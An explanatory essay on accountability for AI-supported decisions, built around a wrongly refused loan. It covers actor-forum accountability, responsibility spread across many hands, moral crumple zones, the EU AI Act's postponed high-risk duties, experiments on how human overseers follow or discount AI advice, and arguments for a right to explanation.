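# Accountability for AI-supported decisions: who must be able to see and challenge how the system works

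## What does it mean to answer for an AI-supported decision?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to score, rank and recommend when they make decisions about people. An AI-supported decision is any decision about a person in which the output of such a system plays a part, whether or not a human takes the final step. Often a human does, as when a caseworker stops a benefit or a recruiter sends a rejection. Accountability for these decisions concerns who has to answer for them, to whom, and what happens if the answer is poor.

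In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability would erode as organisations handed consequential work to computers. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, argued that systems which learn from data worsen the obstacles she had listed. The meaning of "accountability" has also broadened. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) found that writers on medical AI used the word for liability, transparency and responsibility, and that engineers offered blockchains and data loggers as contributions to it. When the word is used this loosely, nobody can check whether a particular bank or hospital is accountable.

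### A loan application

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank sends her details to an outside credit agency, which runs them through a model. The model is a program that has learned from the records of past borrowers how the facts known about them when they applied relate to whether they later repaid. The facts it uses, called features, are her income, existing debts, years in her current job and missed payments. The model produces a score, in this case a predicted probability of repayment between 0 and 1. Her score is 0.76. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 76 of every 100 applicants with that score would repay.

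The bank approves loans that score above 0.80. The bank sets this threshold, and the agency's model would produce the same 0.76 whatever the threshold was. A bank that earns one unit on every loan repaid and loses four on every default breaks even at exactly 0.80, since 0.80 × 1 = 0.20 × 4. The threshold therefore reflects the bank's view of what defaults cost, and a bank that loses less on each default could sensibly lend to the same woman on the same score. At this bank, a loan officer opens the file, sees 0.76 and a recommendation to refuse, and signs.

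The applicant is the affected person. The agency is the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. The loan officer is the final decision-maker, who can approve, change or reject the system's output before it takes effect. Other people act earlier in the process, such as the lenders who report missed payments to the agency and the managers who chose 0.80. A supervisory authority, which is a public body, has legal power to investigate the agency or the bank and to order changes or impose penalties.

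### Actor and forum

The loan officer's signature on the refusal identifies her as the obvious person to answer for it, but it neither obliges her to explain the decision nor gives the applicant a way to ask for an explanation.

Most writers on algorithms borrow their definition of accountability from a study of European government, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The obligation can be informal, but an organisation that has none, and chooses for itself what to disclose and to whom, is doing public relations rather than being accountable.

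People disagree about the last part of the definition. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that there is no accountability without a sanction, because understanding a powerful actor does nothing to restrain it. Bovens also requires that a penalty be possible, though nobody has to impose one. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen who, in many countries, cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress. The broader word seems right for the loan, because the applicant wants a fresh decision, and a body that can get her one matters to her even if it cannot fine the bank.

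The applicant may be able to see how the model works without anyone having to answer her. The bank might publish forty pages on the model. She reads them, notices that the model counts the same missed payment twice, and writes to the bank, which doesn't reply. Bovens treats transparency as only a prerequisite of accountability, because information can be public without any particular forum examining it.

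Suppose instead that the bank publishes nothing but lets every unsuccessful applicant appeal. An applicant can ask the bank to think again, but she cannot say what it should reconsider, since she knows neither the features nor the threshold. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what the record of a decision must preserve, points out that people cannot contest an input or a rule that nobody recorded. The bank's own appeals officer would have the same problem if the file contained only the same 0.76.

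It's less clear who the forum should be. Cooper and colleagues argue that it should include people harmed by faulty conduct, or their representatives. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party to Bovens's pair, with courts often settling the disputes. Bovens was cautious about citizen panels and interest groups, which often lack any power to judge or penalise. The loan example supports both views. The applicant knows things about her life that no inspector knows, but she has little power over the bank on her own. The supervisory authority has far more power but has probably never heard of her.

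They also need to see different things. A court asks whether the refusal was lawful, while an auditor may care more about the error rate over ten thousand files. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, in which each forum wants its own information and applies its own standard. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) builds this idea into its definition of transparency by making it relative to the questions a given role needs answered. The paper adds that even a good answer isn't enough unless the person in that role can use it for the purpose the transparency was meant to serve.

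### Publishing, explaining, justifying, allowing a challenge

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating these four activities as one.

Publishing information means putting it where anyone can find it, as when the agency posts its model's accuracy figures. Explaining a decision means saying how that particular decision was reached, for example that the score was 0.76, the threshold was 0.80, and two missed payments lowered the score most. An explanation can be accurate even when the decision is wrong. If the missed payments belong to another woman with the same name, the explanation still accurately describes how the bank decided, but the bank should have lent the money. An explanation can also serve the bank more than the applicant. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of public submissions on the subject, warns that an organisation could shape its explanations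 so that fewer people object.

Justifying the use of a system is a different job. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" for the case for deploying a model at all, across everyone it will score: that it predicts reliably, that it treats groups fairly, that its use is legitimate. Developers and the organisations that use the model carry the burden of proof, and experts do the checking, because an ordinary borrower can't be expected to validate a statistical model. (Usage varies. In *Record Sufficiency* a justification is the set of reasons that make a single decision acceptable.)

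Allowing a challenge means giving the affected person a way to have a past decision reviewed and reversed. Huang and Grote point out that this shifts the burden to the applicant, who has to find the error in an organisation that may prefer she didn't. Evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough to start a review, but overturning the refusal should require stronger evidence. Their argument addresses decisions made without a human, and they admit that involving one makes matters harder. The loan officer might have misused a sound score or could have corrected for a bad one, so the applicant needs to know where the score came from and what the officer did with it.

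Banks may also advise a rejected applicant to pay off some debt and apply next year. Researchers call this recourse, and it is easy to mistake for a challenge. Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct and that the applicant should change. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes a challenger as someone who maintains that she would have repaid the loan as she was, and who wants the decision to change. What the law entitles her to know is a separate matter and varies from place to place.

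### How responsibility gets lost

The missed payments in the applicant's file weren't hers. Another lender reported them under a common name, the agency's software attached them to the wrong file, and the model weighted them as it had been trained to. The bank's managers had set a threshold without asking how often files get mixed up, and the officer signed the refusal. Each of them has a decent defence against the charge of having wrongly refused a loan, and if every defence is accepted, no one is answerable for the decision.

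The political theorist Dennis Thompson writes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that where many people contribute to a result, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for it. He calls this the problem of many hands, but he thinks it excuses less than people hope. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) starts from the usual test, under which someone is responsible for an outcome if her act or omission helped cause it and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. It then challenges the standard excuses.

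One excuse is that somebody else would have done the same. The loan officer can say this with some truth, since any colleague following the rule would also have refused the loan. But if that clears her, it clears each of her colleagues too, and no one counts as having caused the refusal. Thompson avoids this by counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient cause been present. Another excuse is ignorance. The bank's managers didn't know about this particular file, but on Thompson's account they can still be responsible if mix-ups of this sort are common enough that a competent manager would expect them and take precautions.

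Even so, the harm an organisation does often exceeds anything its members did individually. Courts and regulators often hold only the organisation responsible, because they then needn't establish which official did what. Thompson accepts fines on organisations but objects to stopping there, since that treats careless and careful employees alike and gives no one in particular a reason to fix the fault.

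Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can be held morally and legally responsible for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver.

Elish's best-documented case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of how much water was left in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers reported human error. Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes, but the coverage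 omitted the design of the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running for weeks with a pipe they knew was giving trouble.

Elish draws on a few famous accidents, including the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. These can't establish how often the same thing happens in office work, where mistakes such as a wrongly refused loan get little publicity. Still, the loan officer's position looks similar to that of the operators in those accidents. The officer chose neither the features nor the threshold and can't see how the agency matched its files, yet if the applicant complains, the bank can say that a trained member of staff reviewed the application. Nissenbaum had described the reverse, in which people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Blaming either the officer or the computer draws attention away from the organisations that built the system and chose to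 use it.

Giving the officer less room to err doesn't solve this. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of moral responsibility in human oversight, sets out the dilemma: restricting what an overseer can do may make the outcome safer, but it weakens the link between her actions and the result, and that link was the reason for putting her there. A bank that forbids its officers to approve anything below 0.80 may well make fewer bad loans. It will also have officers who can't meaningfully answer for the refusals. (Whether officers with more freedom would catch the errors is an empirical question, and the experiments give reason for doubt.)

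Thompson's remedy is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. An organisation should name specific people to oversee how it makes decisions and to fix what is broken, so that if they fail to, everyone knows whom to ask. At the bank, one manager might answer for how often the agency's files are wrong and for what happened to the people affected. He concedes the irony that this adds more hands. He also sees a tension, because the overseer has to be independent of the people she watches and yet know the organisation well, and that knowledge tends to come from being close to them.

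### Roles and dates in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also assigns duties in advance, mainly to organisations. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the current text. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. The agency is therefore a provider and the bank a deployer, while the loan officer, as the bank's employee, is neither. The Act's scope includes affected persons in the EU, and national market surveillance authorities do most of the supervising. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring and recruitment, and do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications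 regulator AKOS, explains that an amendment EU legislators adopted on 8 July 2026 moved these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the agency's model is in service before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly afterwards, the bank could keep using it to refuse loans for years without the high-risk duties applying.

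## Can the final human decision-maker correct the system's errors?

The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, which requires assigning a person to monitor the system and step in when it goes wrong. Many organisations already have someone in that position, such as the bank's loan officer. To correct the refusal, she would have had to doubt the score of 0.76, discover that the missed payments belonged to another woman, trust that discovery over the score, and be free to approve the loan. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could have kept her from doubting the score. People also make mistakes by trusting machines too little, and experiments have found many examples of both errors.

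### Following a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist candidates for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three. Two candidates were White men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were about equally well qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, to catch people who weren't paying attention. Three places can't be split evenly between two groups, so every shortlist that left out the unsuitable candidate favoured one group.

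The researchers simulated the AI and set its bias. For the better-paid jobs, participants favoured the White candidates about 49% of the time, both when they had no recommendation and when the recommendation was even-handed. The figure rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. The researchers also tried a milder bias, modelled on what they had measured in real language models, and participants' choices matched the AI's closely, with no significant difference between the two rates. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices.

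The 90% comes from the most lopsided recommendations, and the design made the AI easy to follow. The four serious candidates were equally good, so participants could accept its recommendations without choosing a worse candidate, and the researchers hadn't mentioned that it might favour a race. The experiment is good evidence that a biased recommendation can decide the choice between similarly good candidates. It doesn't show whether people would shortlist a clearly worse candidate, because the AI never recommended one.

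The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with professionals and warned those who were given the biased model. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a profitable investment to give back to the person who had lent them the money. The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well.

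About a third of the professionals chose without recommendations. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" model that used both attributes and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without recommendations, they favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women, while the generic model turned it into a preference for men and also shifted choices against Italians.

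Yet these professionals hardly deferred to the model. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by following every recommendation. They overrode the model partly because of their own preferences about applicants' gender and nationality, which influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That label fits the average behavior, but a woman who applied to someone using the generic model could still be disadvantaged.

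### Missing an error in plain sight

In both experiments the right choice was hard to know. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed that difficulty. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list that marked each of the five answers as right or wrong. Some teachers saw four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the rest that an AI system had.

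When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.38 points if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labelled as the AI's. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds increased the difference to 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error under the colleague label. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no reliable difference.

That asymmetry is bad for people in the applicant's position, since she needed somebody to catch an unduly harsh output. The suggested grade was three points off, and teachers who could have counted the right answers still ended up almost half that far off when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's. Some of this may be ordinary anchoring on the first number they saw, but the experiment can't show how much because it had no group that graded without a suggestion.

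The reason the AI label mattered is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated human graders as more able. The effect appeared among younger, more highly educated and more technically confident teachers and not among the others, but the differences between these groups were uncertain. At the least, familiarity with technology didn't protect teachers from the effect.

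### Explanations, wanted and unwanted

An overseer can also choose not to learn what drove the system's prediction. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided on real $10,000 loans. They could look at an AI's prediction of default and, separately, at an explanation of what had driven it. According to a summary of the paper in Altiorem, an online research library, some participants received a fixed 50 cents, and the others received a dollar if the borrower repaid.

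Participants with a stake in repayment asked for the AI's prediction more often than those on fixed pay, but they were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This was a 19.5% increase, so about 45% of those on fixed pay must have avoided it too. The explanation could reveal that the AI had marked borrowers down for being female or non-White, and people who saw this became more likely to override the AI, even though its recommendation was the profitable one. The extra avoidance faded when the explanation looked purely financial or the profiles hid the borrowers' demographics. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, meaning that people preferred not to learn something that would make a profitable decision uncomfortable.

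Some of the neglect arose because people didn't see the point of an explanation. In a second experiment, participants who received private information that made an explanation more useful offered about a quarter less for it. A brief tutorial raised their offers by almost as much. Training might therefore help a loan officer who doesn't see why an explanation is useful, but it seems less likely to help one whose bonus depends on not looking at it.

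*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports that showing every decision-maker an explanation of the system's bias helps. Forty-eight Americans without special expertise decided whether to grant parole under three conditions, in varying order: unaided, with a simulated AI's recommendations, and with the recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on White candidates was 27 percentage points unaided, 17 with the recommendations alone and 11 with the chart added. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, but more of the refusals were correct with the chart (63%, against 45% unaided).

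The participants made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps in accuracy between the groups when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time on both groups would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32, which is close to the reported figures. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers wouldn't matter, but the arithmetic suggests that they could account for most of the improvement. The figure for correct refusals has a similar weakness, because someone who makes 8 decisions refuses only a few people. The study would be worth repeating with equal numbers of decisions.

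### Giving the AI too little weight

Automation bias is only part of the problem, and teaching staff to be more sceptical could backfire. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) shows how. The researchers asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true. Each participant saw 30 statements, along with the probability that each was true as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. Participants could search the web, and they earned more for correct answers. The probabilities were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements with a probability of 0.8 were true.

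The researchers estimated how often people judged a statement correctly after seeing *x*, the AI's probability that it was true. Someone who copied the AI, answering "true" when *x* was above one half and "false" when it was below, would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). At *x* = 0.5, where copying would have been right half the time, people were right 62% of the time. But when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had copied the AI. At 0.24, for instance, copying would have been right 76% of the time, and the estimate for people was 73%. These opposite results nearly cancelled out, so people with the AI scored 73.5% overall, and the AI alone would have scored 73.3%.

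Participants mostly overrated their own judgement rather than underrating the AI's. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided, yet they still overruled the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement, with an accuracy of 75.1%, lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and gives people the rest. The results of a follow-up experiment were close to their predictions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some cases to people but would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

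It would be rash to copy this arrangement into lending. A model can be well calibrated over thousands of files and still be wrong about the few that contain somebody else's debts, and the score doesn't show which files those are. If the bank sent its officer only the files near the threshold, she would never see a mixed-up file with a bad score far from the threshold.

Experts discount AI too. In *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), 372 Danish primary care physicians judged written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. For some the signal appeared as an AI prediction, and for others as the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. It was equally accurate either way, but physicians changed their beliefs 41% less when it came from the AI. About a third largely ignored the AI. Those who used it treated positive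 and negative results as equally informative, which they weren't, and counted a redundant second signal as fresh evidence. In this setting the AI signal led to more antibiotic prescriptions.

An overseer who often overrules a system may look independent without being good at catching its errors. Suppose a system makes 100 loan decisions and gets 10 wrong. An officer who reverses 30 of the 100 decisions at random will, on average, fix 3 mistakes and spoil 27 good decisions, which leaves 34 wrong instead of 10.

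### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people very different things to work with.

| Study | Who decided | What they had to go on | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 528 online participants, US | CVs of equally qualified candidates; no warning about bias | Followed the AI's bias closely |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 HR and banking professionals, Italy and Germany | Short profiles; a warning if the model was biased | Ignored much of the advice, but the bias still shifted their choices |
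| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers, Greece | An exercise with each answer marked right or wrong | Corrected harsh grades less when the label said AI |
| Chan | Online participants acting as loan officers | A prediction and an explanation, both optional | Avoided explanations more when pay depended on repayment |
| Daish and colleagues | 48 non-experts, US | Profiles, and in one condition a chart of the AI's supposed bias | Agreed with the AI about equally often with and without the chart |
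| Agarwal and colleagues | 1,501 online participants, US | Web search, a calibrated probability, and the right answer after each statement | Gave confident predictions too little weight |
| Huang and colleagues | 372 primary care physicians, Denmark | Written cases and a diagnostic signal | Gave an AI signal less weight than an equally accurate dipstick |

Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the studies made different comparisons. Wilson and colleagues compared people's choices with those made without a recommendation, and found a large shift. Agarwal and colleagues compared people's accuracy with the accuracy of copying the AI, and found that people hadn't shifted enough. A person can shift a lot but still not enough, and Gaudeul and colleagues, who made both comparisons, found both results.

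People's independent evidence also varied. The fact-checkers could look things up and the physicians had a case history, so they had something to set against the AI. Wilson's participants had four minutes and no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another. The loan officer, with a score and a recommendation in the file, is probably closer to them than to the fact-checkers. (Nobody in these experiments spent months approving files for an employer, so none of them yields a rate at which real loan officers catch errors.)

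### What an overseer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has looked at the working conditions that experiments tend to leave out. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, many of which concern the employer more than the person overseeing the system.

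Organisations make two assumptions about the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over to a human when it meets anything else. But the system often cannot recognise an unusual case. A credit model, for example, can score a mixed-up file just as it would a clean one.

Automated systems can influence the judgement of the people supervising them, although organisations often assume that they don't, and that a supervised decision isn't automated. Police in Durham, England, had the final say over suspects whom a tool called HART had rated for their risk of reoffending, but they frequently followed its rating. In Spain, an external audit found that officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because officers should agree with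 a tool that is usually right. The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system treat it as if it were deciding by itself, whatever the law calls such decisions.

Human oversight also depends on overseers having the authority to decide, knowing what to do, and having a workable way to override the system. Poland's public employment service showed how all three conditions can fail in one office. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and the system presented its results in a way that made them difficult to assess. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

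An employer also cannot assume that the overseer is able to do the task or intends to protect the people affected. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Under Robodebt, a scheme that matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax data, Australian officials had the power to stop wrong debt notices. Many let them through without proper review because management had set targets for volume. In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness.

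The EDPS is also wary of the idea that explanations improve oversight. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants and did worse when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. As the fact-checking results illustrate, a human working with a machine doesn't reliably do better than either one alone. The remaining assumption is that oversight can make up for a system's defects.

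The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Most of the practical advice follows from these conditions. Overseers need enough time, expertise in the subject, and an interface that gives them enough detail without overwhelming them. Even the colour in which a screen displays a decision can lead someone to accept it too quickly. Training should include cases in which the system failed, which can reduce automation bias. Where there is time, overseers can record their own judgement before seeing the system's output. A second person can also assess the case without knowing what the first one decided.

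At the bank, this would mean letting the officer see the payment records and where each one came from before she sees the score. It would also mean that approving a loan with a score of 0.76 didn't count against her at her next review. Both changes would lose the bank some of the speed it bought the score for.

### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that the usual oversight rules do harm. He cites evidence that people are unable to provide the oversight these rules require, so the rules create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial system because a human will supposedly catch its mistakes. Afterwards, both the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who becomes the "moral crumple zone." Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm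 at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the system went into use.

The EDPS accepts much of this. It warns that relying on operators as the final safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and it too wants institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval, before deployment. It would ban systems that violate fundamental rights rather than assign someone to supervise them. But most of its paper is about how to improve oversight, which suggests it doesn't consider oversight hopeless.

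Some experimental evidence supports that more hopeful view. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes people sorting simple patterns of dark and light cells, a task they found easy. Those helped by a biased AI made more errors than an unassisted group on the patterns where its advice was misleading. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that a warning reduced this effect among non-experts doing a simulated medical task. The Joint Research Centre's professionals were also warned, and the generic model still influenced them. But everyone with that model received the warning, so nobody knows how they would have behaved without it.

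Fact-checkers with GPT-4o's help were right more often than the 67.3% that Agarwal and colleagues predicted for people working alone, and they clearly beat the model on the statements it was unsure about. The evidence better supports the claim that people often fail to oversee AI under the conditions in which organisations put them than the claim that they can't do it at all. Nobody can tell from a job title whether they will fail, so Green's demand for evidence is still justified. A bank that cites its loan officer as a safeguard should know how often she catches a planted error in a realistic file and how often she makes a good decision worse. Finding this out partly requires monitoring her work once the system is in use.

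Even with good results on such a test, the officer would be unable to find some errors. If the threshold is too high, or the model underrates people who have recently changed jobs, each refusal may look reasonable, and the fault shows only when someone compares thousands of outcomes. If an applicant's file contains someone else's missed payments, the applicant would see the mistake at once, but the officer has never met her, and the file looks like any other.

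## Why should anyone else be able to see how the system works?

The applicant can spot the mix-up, which is a practical reason to show her the file, but this doesn't establish that the bank has a duty to show it to her, or that it owes anything to people whose files are correct. Some philosophers base such a duty on what affected people need to do for themselves, and others on what a community may demand of those who hold power over its members.

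### Acting for oneself

Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know, and he can't appeal. What he lacks, she says, is informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules, planning so as to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected afterwards. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

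1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever they can't avoid an institution that has power over them.
2. Opaque rules and opaque models threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Nobody could reasonably object to what the explanations cost.

It follows that people in this position have a right to an explanation.

The first premise can cover the applicant even though nobody forced her to ask for a loan, because Vredenburgh also counts an institution as unavoidable if people would lose too much by doing without it, and she includes private firms. Credit qualifies where people need it for something like an education. The argument is weaker where banks use different scoring models, since someone refused by one bank can try another. But if the other banks buy their scores from the same agency, the stranger's missed payments will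 count against the applicant there too.

The third premise is harder to defend, because people sometimes manage without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in the United States. Each application included a personality test, and all the employers rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used that one piece of evidence to file a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency.

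Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. Even those who learn which fact counted against them often can't tell what is wrong with using it. A woman who loses a job offer over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it. Vredenburgh therefore wants organisations to disclose both their rules and the reasons for them. Vredenburgh also wants them to help people plan by saying what generally causes the outcome the organisation cares about, such as repayment of a loan.

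To keep the cost down, she would let organisations describe their rules in general terms instead of reconstructing each decision. Her example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent out wrong debt notices because it assumed people earned their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first six months and nothing in the next six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were properly claiming benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could see the mistake and correct it without an explanation of their own case.

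That worked because the mistake was in the rule, whereas the bank's mistake is in the woman's record. She has never missed a payment, so a general statement that missed payments lower the score would only puzzle her. She needs to see her own file. Vredenburgh allows for this, because she would require more personal explanations where a mistaken refusal of credit does more damage to someone's prospects.

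Her argument depends on what people could do with an explanation. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) focuses instead on the decision-maker, who owes proper consideration to the people it decides about and may violate that duty by relying on an opaque system. On this view, the applicant could have a complaint against the bank even if she would never have read an explanation.

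### Power that the public can check

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Seth Lazar (2022) argues that organisations owe explanations mainly to the political community. AI lets a few people affect a great many lives. The head of a company that sells a tool for predicting reoffending, for instance, can influence bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to change its definition of fairness. Lazar thinks that people with such power, besides using it wisely, must follow proper procedures, such as applying known rules consistently, and must have the community's authorisation. A reasonably competent citizen has to be able to check both the procedures and the authorisation, so the powerful must be able to explain how they decide.

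Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer choose 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter that he didn't drop. The constable can't show that anyone appointed her, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority, although it meant to.

A community can check a system without an explanation of every decision. An organisation can meet Lazar's requirement by explaining the system as a whole, provided that it could account for particular decisions if asked. Its explanation should cover which rules the system applies, what data it learned from, whether a trivial change in the input would alter the result, and who made the choices behind the system.

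This argument is weaker for the loan applicant than for someone claiming a benefit, because a benefits agency acts in the community's name, while a company in an ordinary market acts only with its permission. Lazar holds that the company must still be able to show its authorisation, but he allows that the procedural standards may not apply to it. Even the benefit claimant might learn nothing herself if the agency explained its system only to her elected representatives.

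A related argument appeals to public reason, the idea that rules and decisions must rest on principles people can share despite their different beliefs. Huang and Grote take it from Reuben Binns, who applied it to algorithms in 2018. The bank could probably meet this standard for its threshold of 0.80, because even an applicant who dislikes it can accept that defaults cost money. The bank would find it harder to defend a score that used her browsing history, which Lazar gives as an example of evidence that shouldn't affect creditworthiness. The bank could say that browsing history predicts default, but borrowers might not have to accept that reason.

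Lazar thinks a justification alone is not enough, because it can show that a decision was acceptable without showing how anyone reached it. People may also need an explanation most when the decision was unjustified. Even if the bank could fully justify its lending rule, the missed payments would still be someone else's.

Lazar argues that patients can accept drugs that work for reasons nobody knows because trials measure whether the treatment works, and because patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, whose interests match theirs. An unexplained lending score is different because the bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. The bank's interests also differ from applicants', since it turns away many who would repay in order to avoid a smaller number who wouldn't.

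### Are human decisions any clearer?

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues raised the worry that people apply a double standard when they demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans. A loan officer working without a model might refuse someone because of a vague impression and invent a respectable reason later. As Lazar puts the objection, nobody really knows why humans decide as they do, so if legitimate power requires explanations, human institutions don't meet that requirement either.

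Lazar replies that the explanations he has in mind don't require anyone to read minds. An institution can say what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it gave and who had the authority to decide, whether the decision was made by a loan officer or a model. Vredenburgh's right likewise covers any institution in which people must act for themselves, including one without computers, such as the court in *The Trial*.

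These replies answer the charge of inconsistency but don't settle whether algorithms should face stricter requirements than people. Vredenburgh thinks the requirements should be at least as strict for algorithms, partly because explaining them can take fewer resources. Algorithms can also affect more people. An officer with an odd prejudice affects the people whose cases she handles, while an agency's faulty model affects applicants at every bank that buys its scores.

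### Asking too much of institutions

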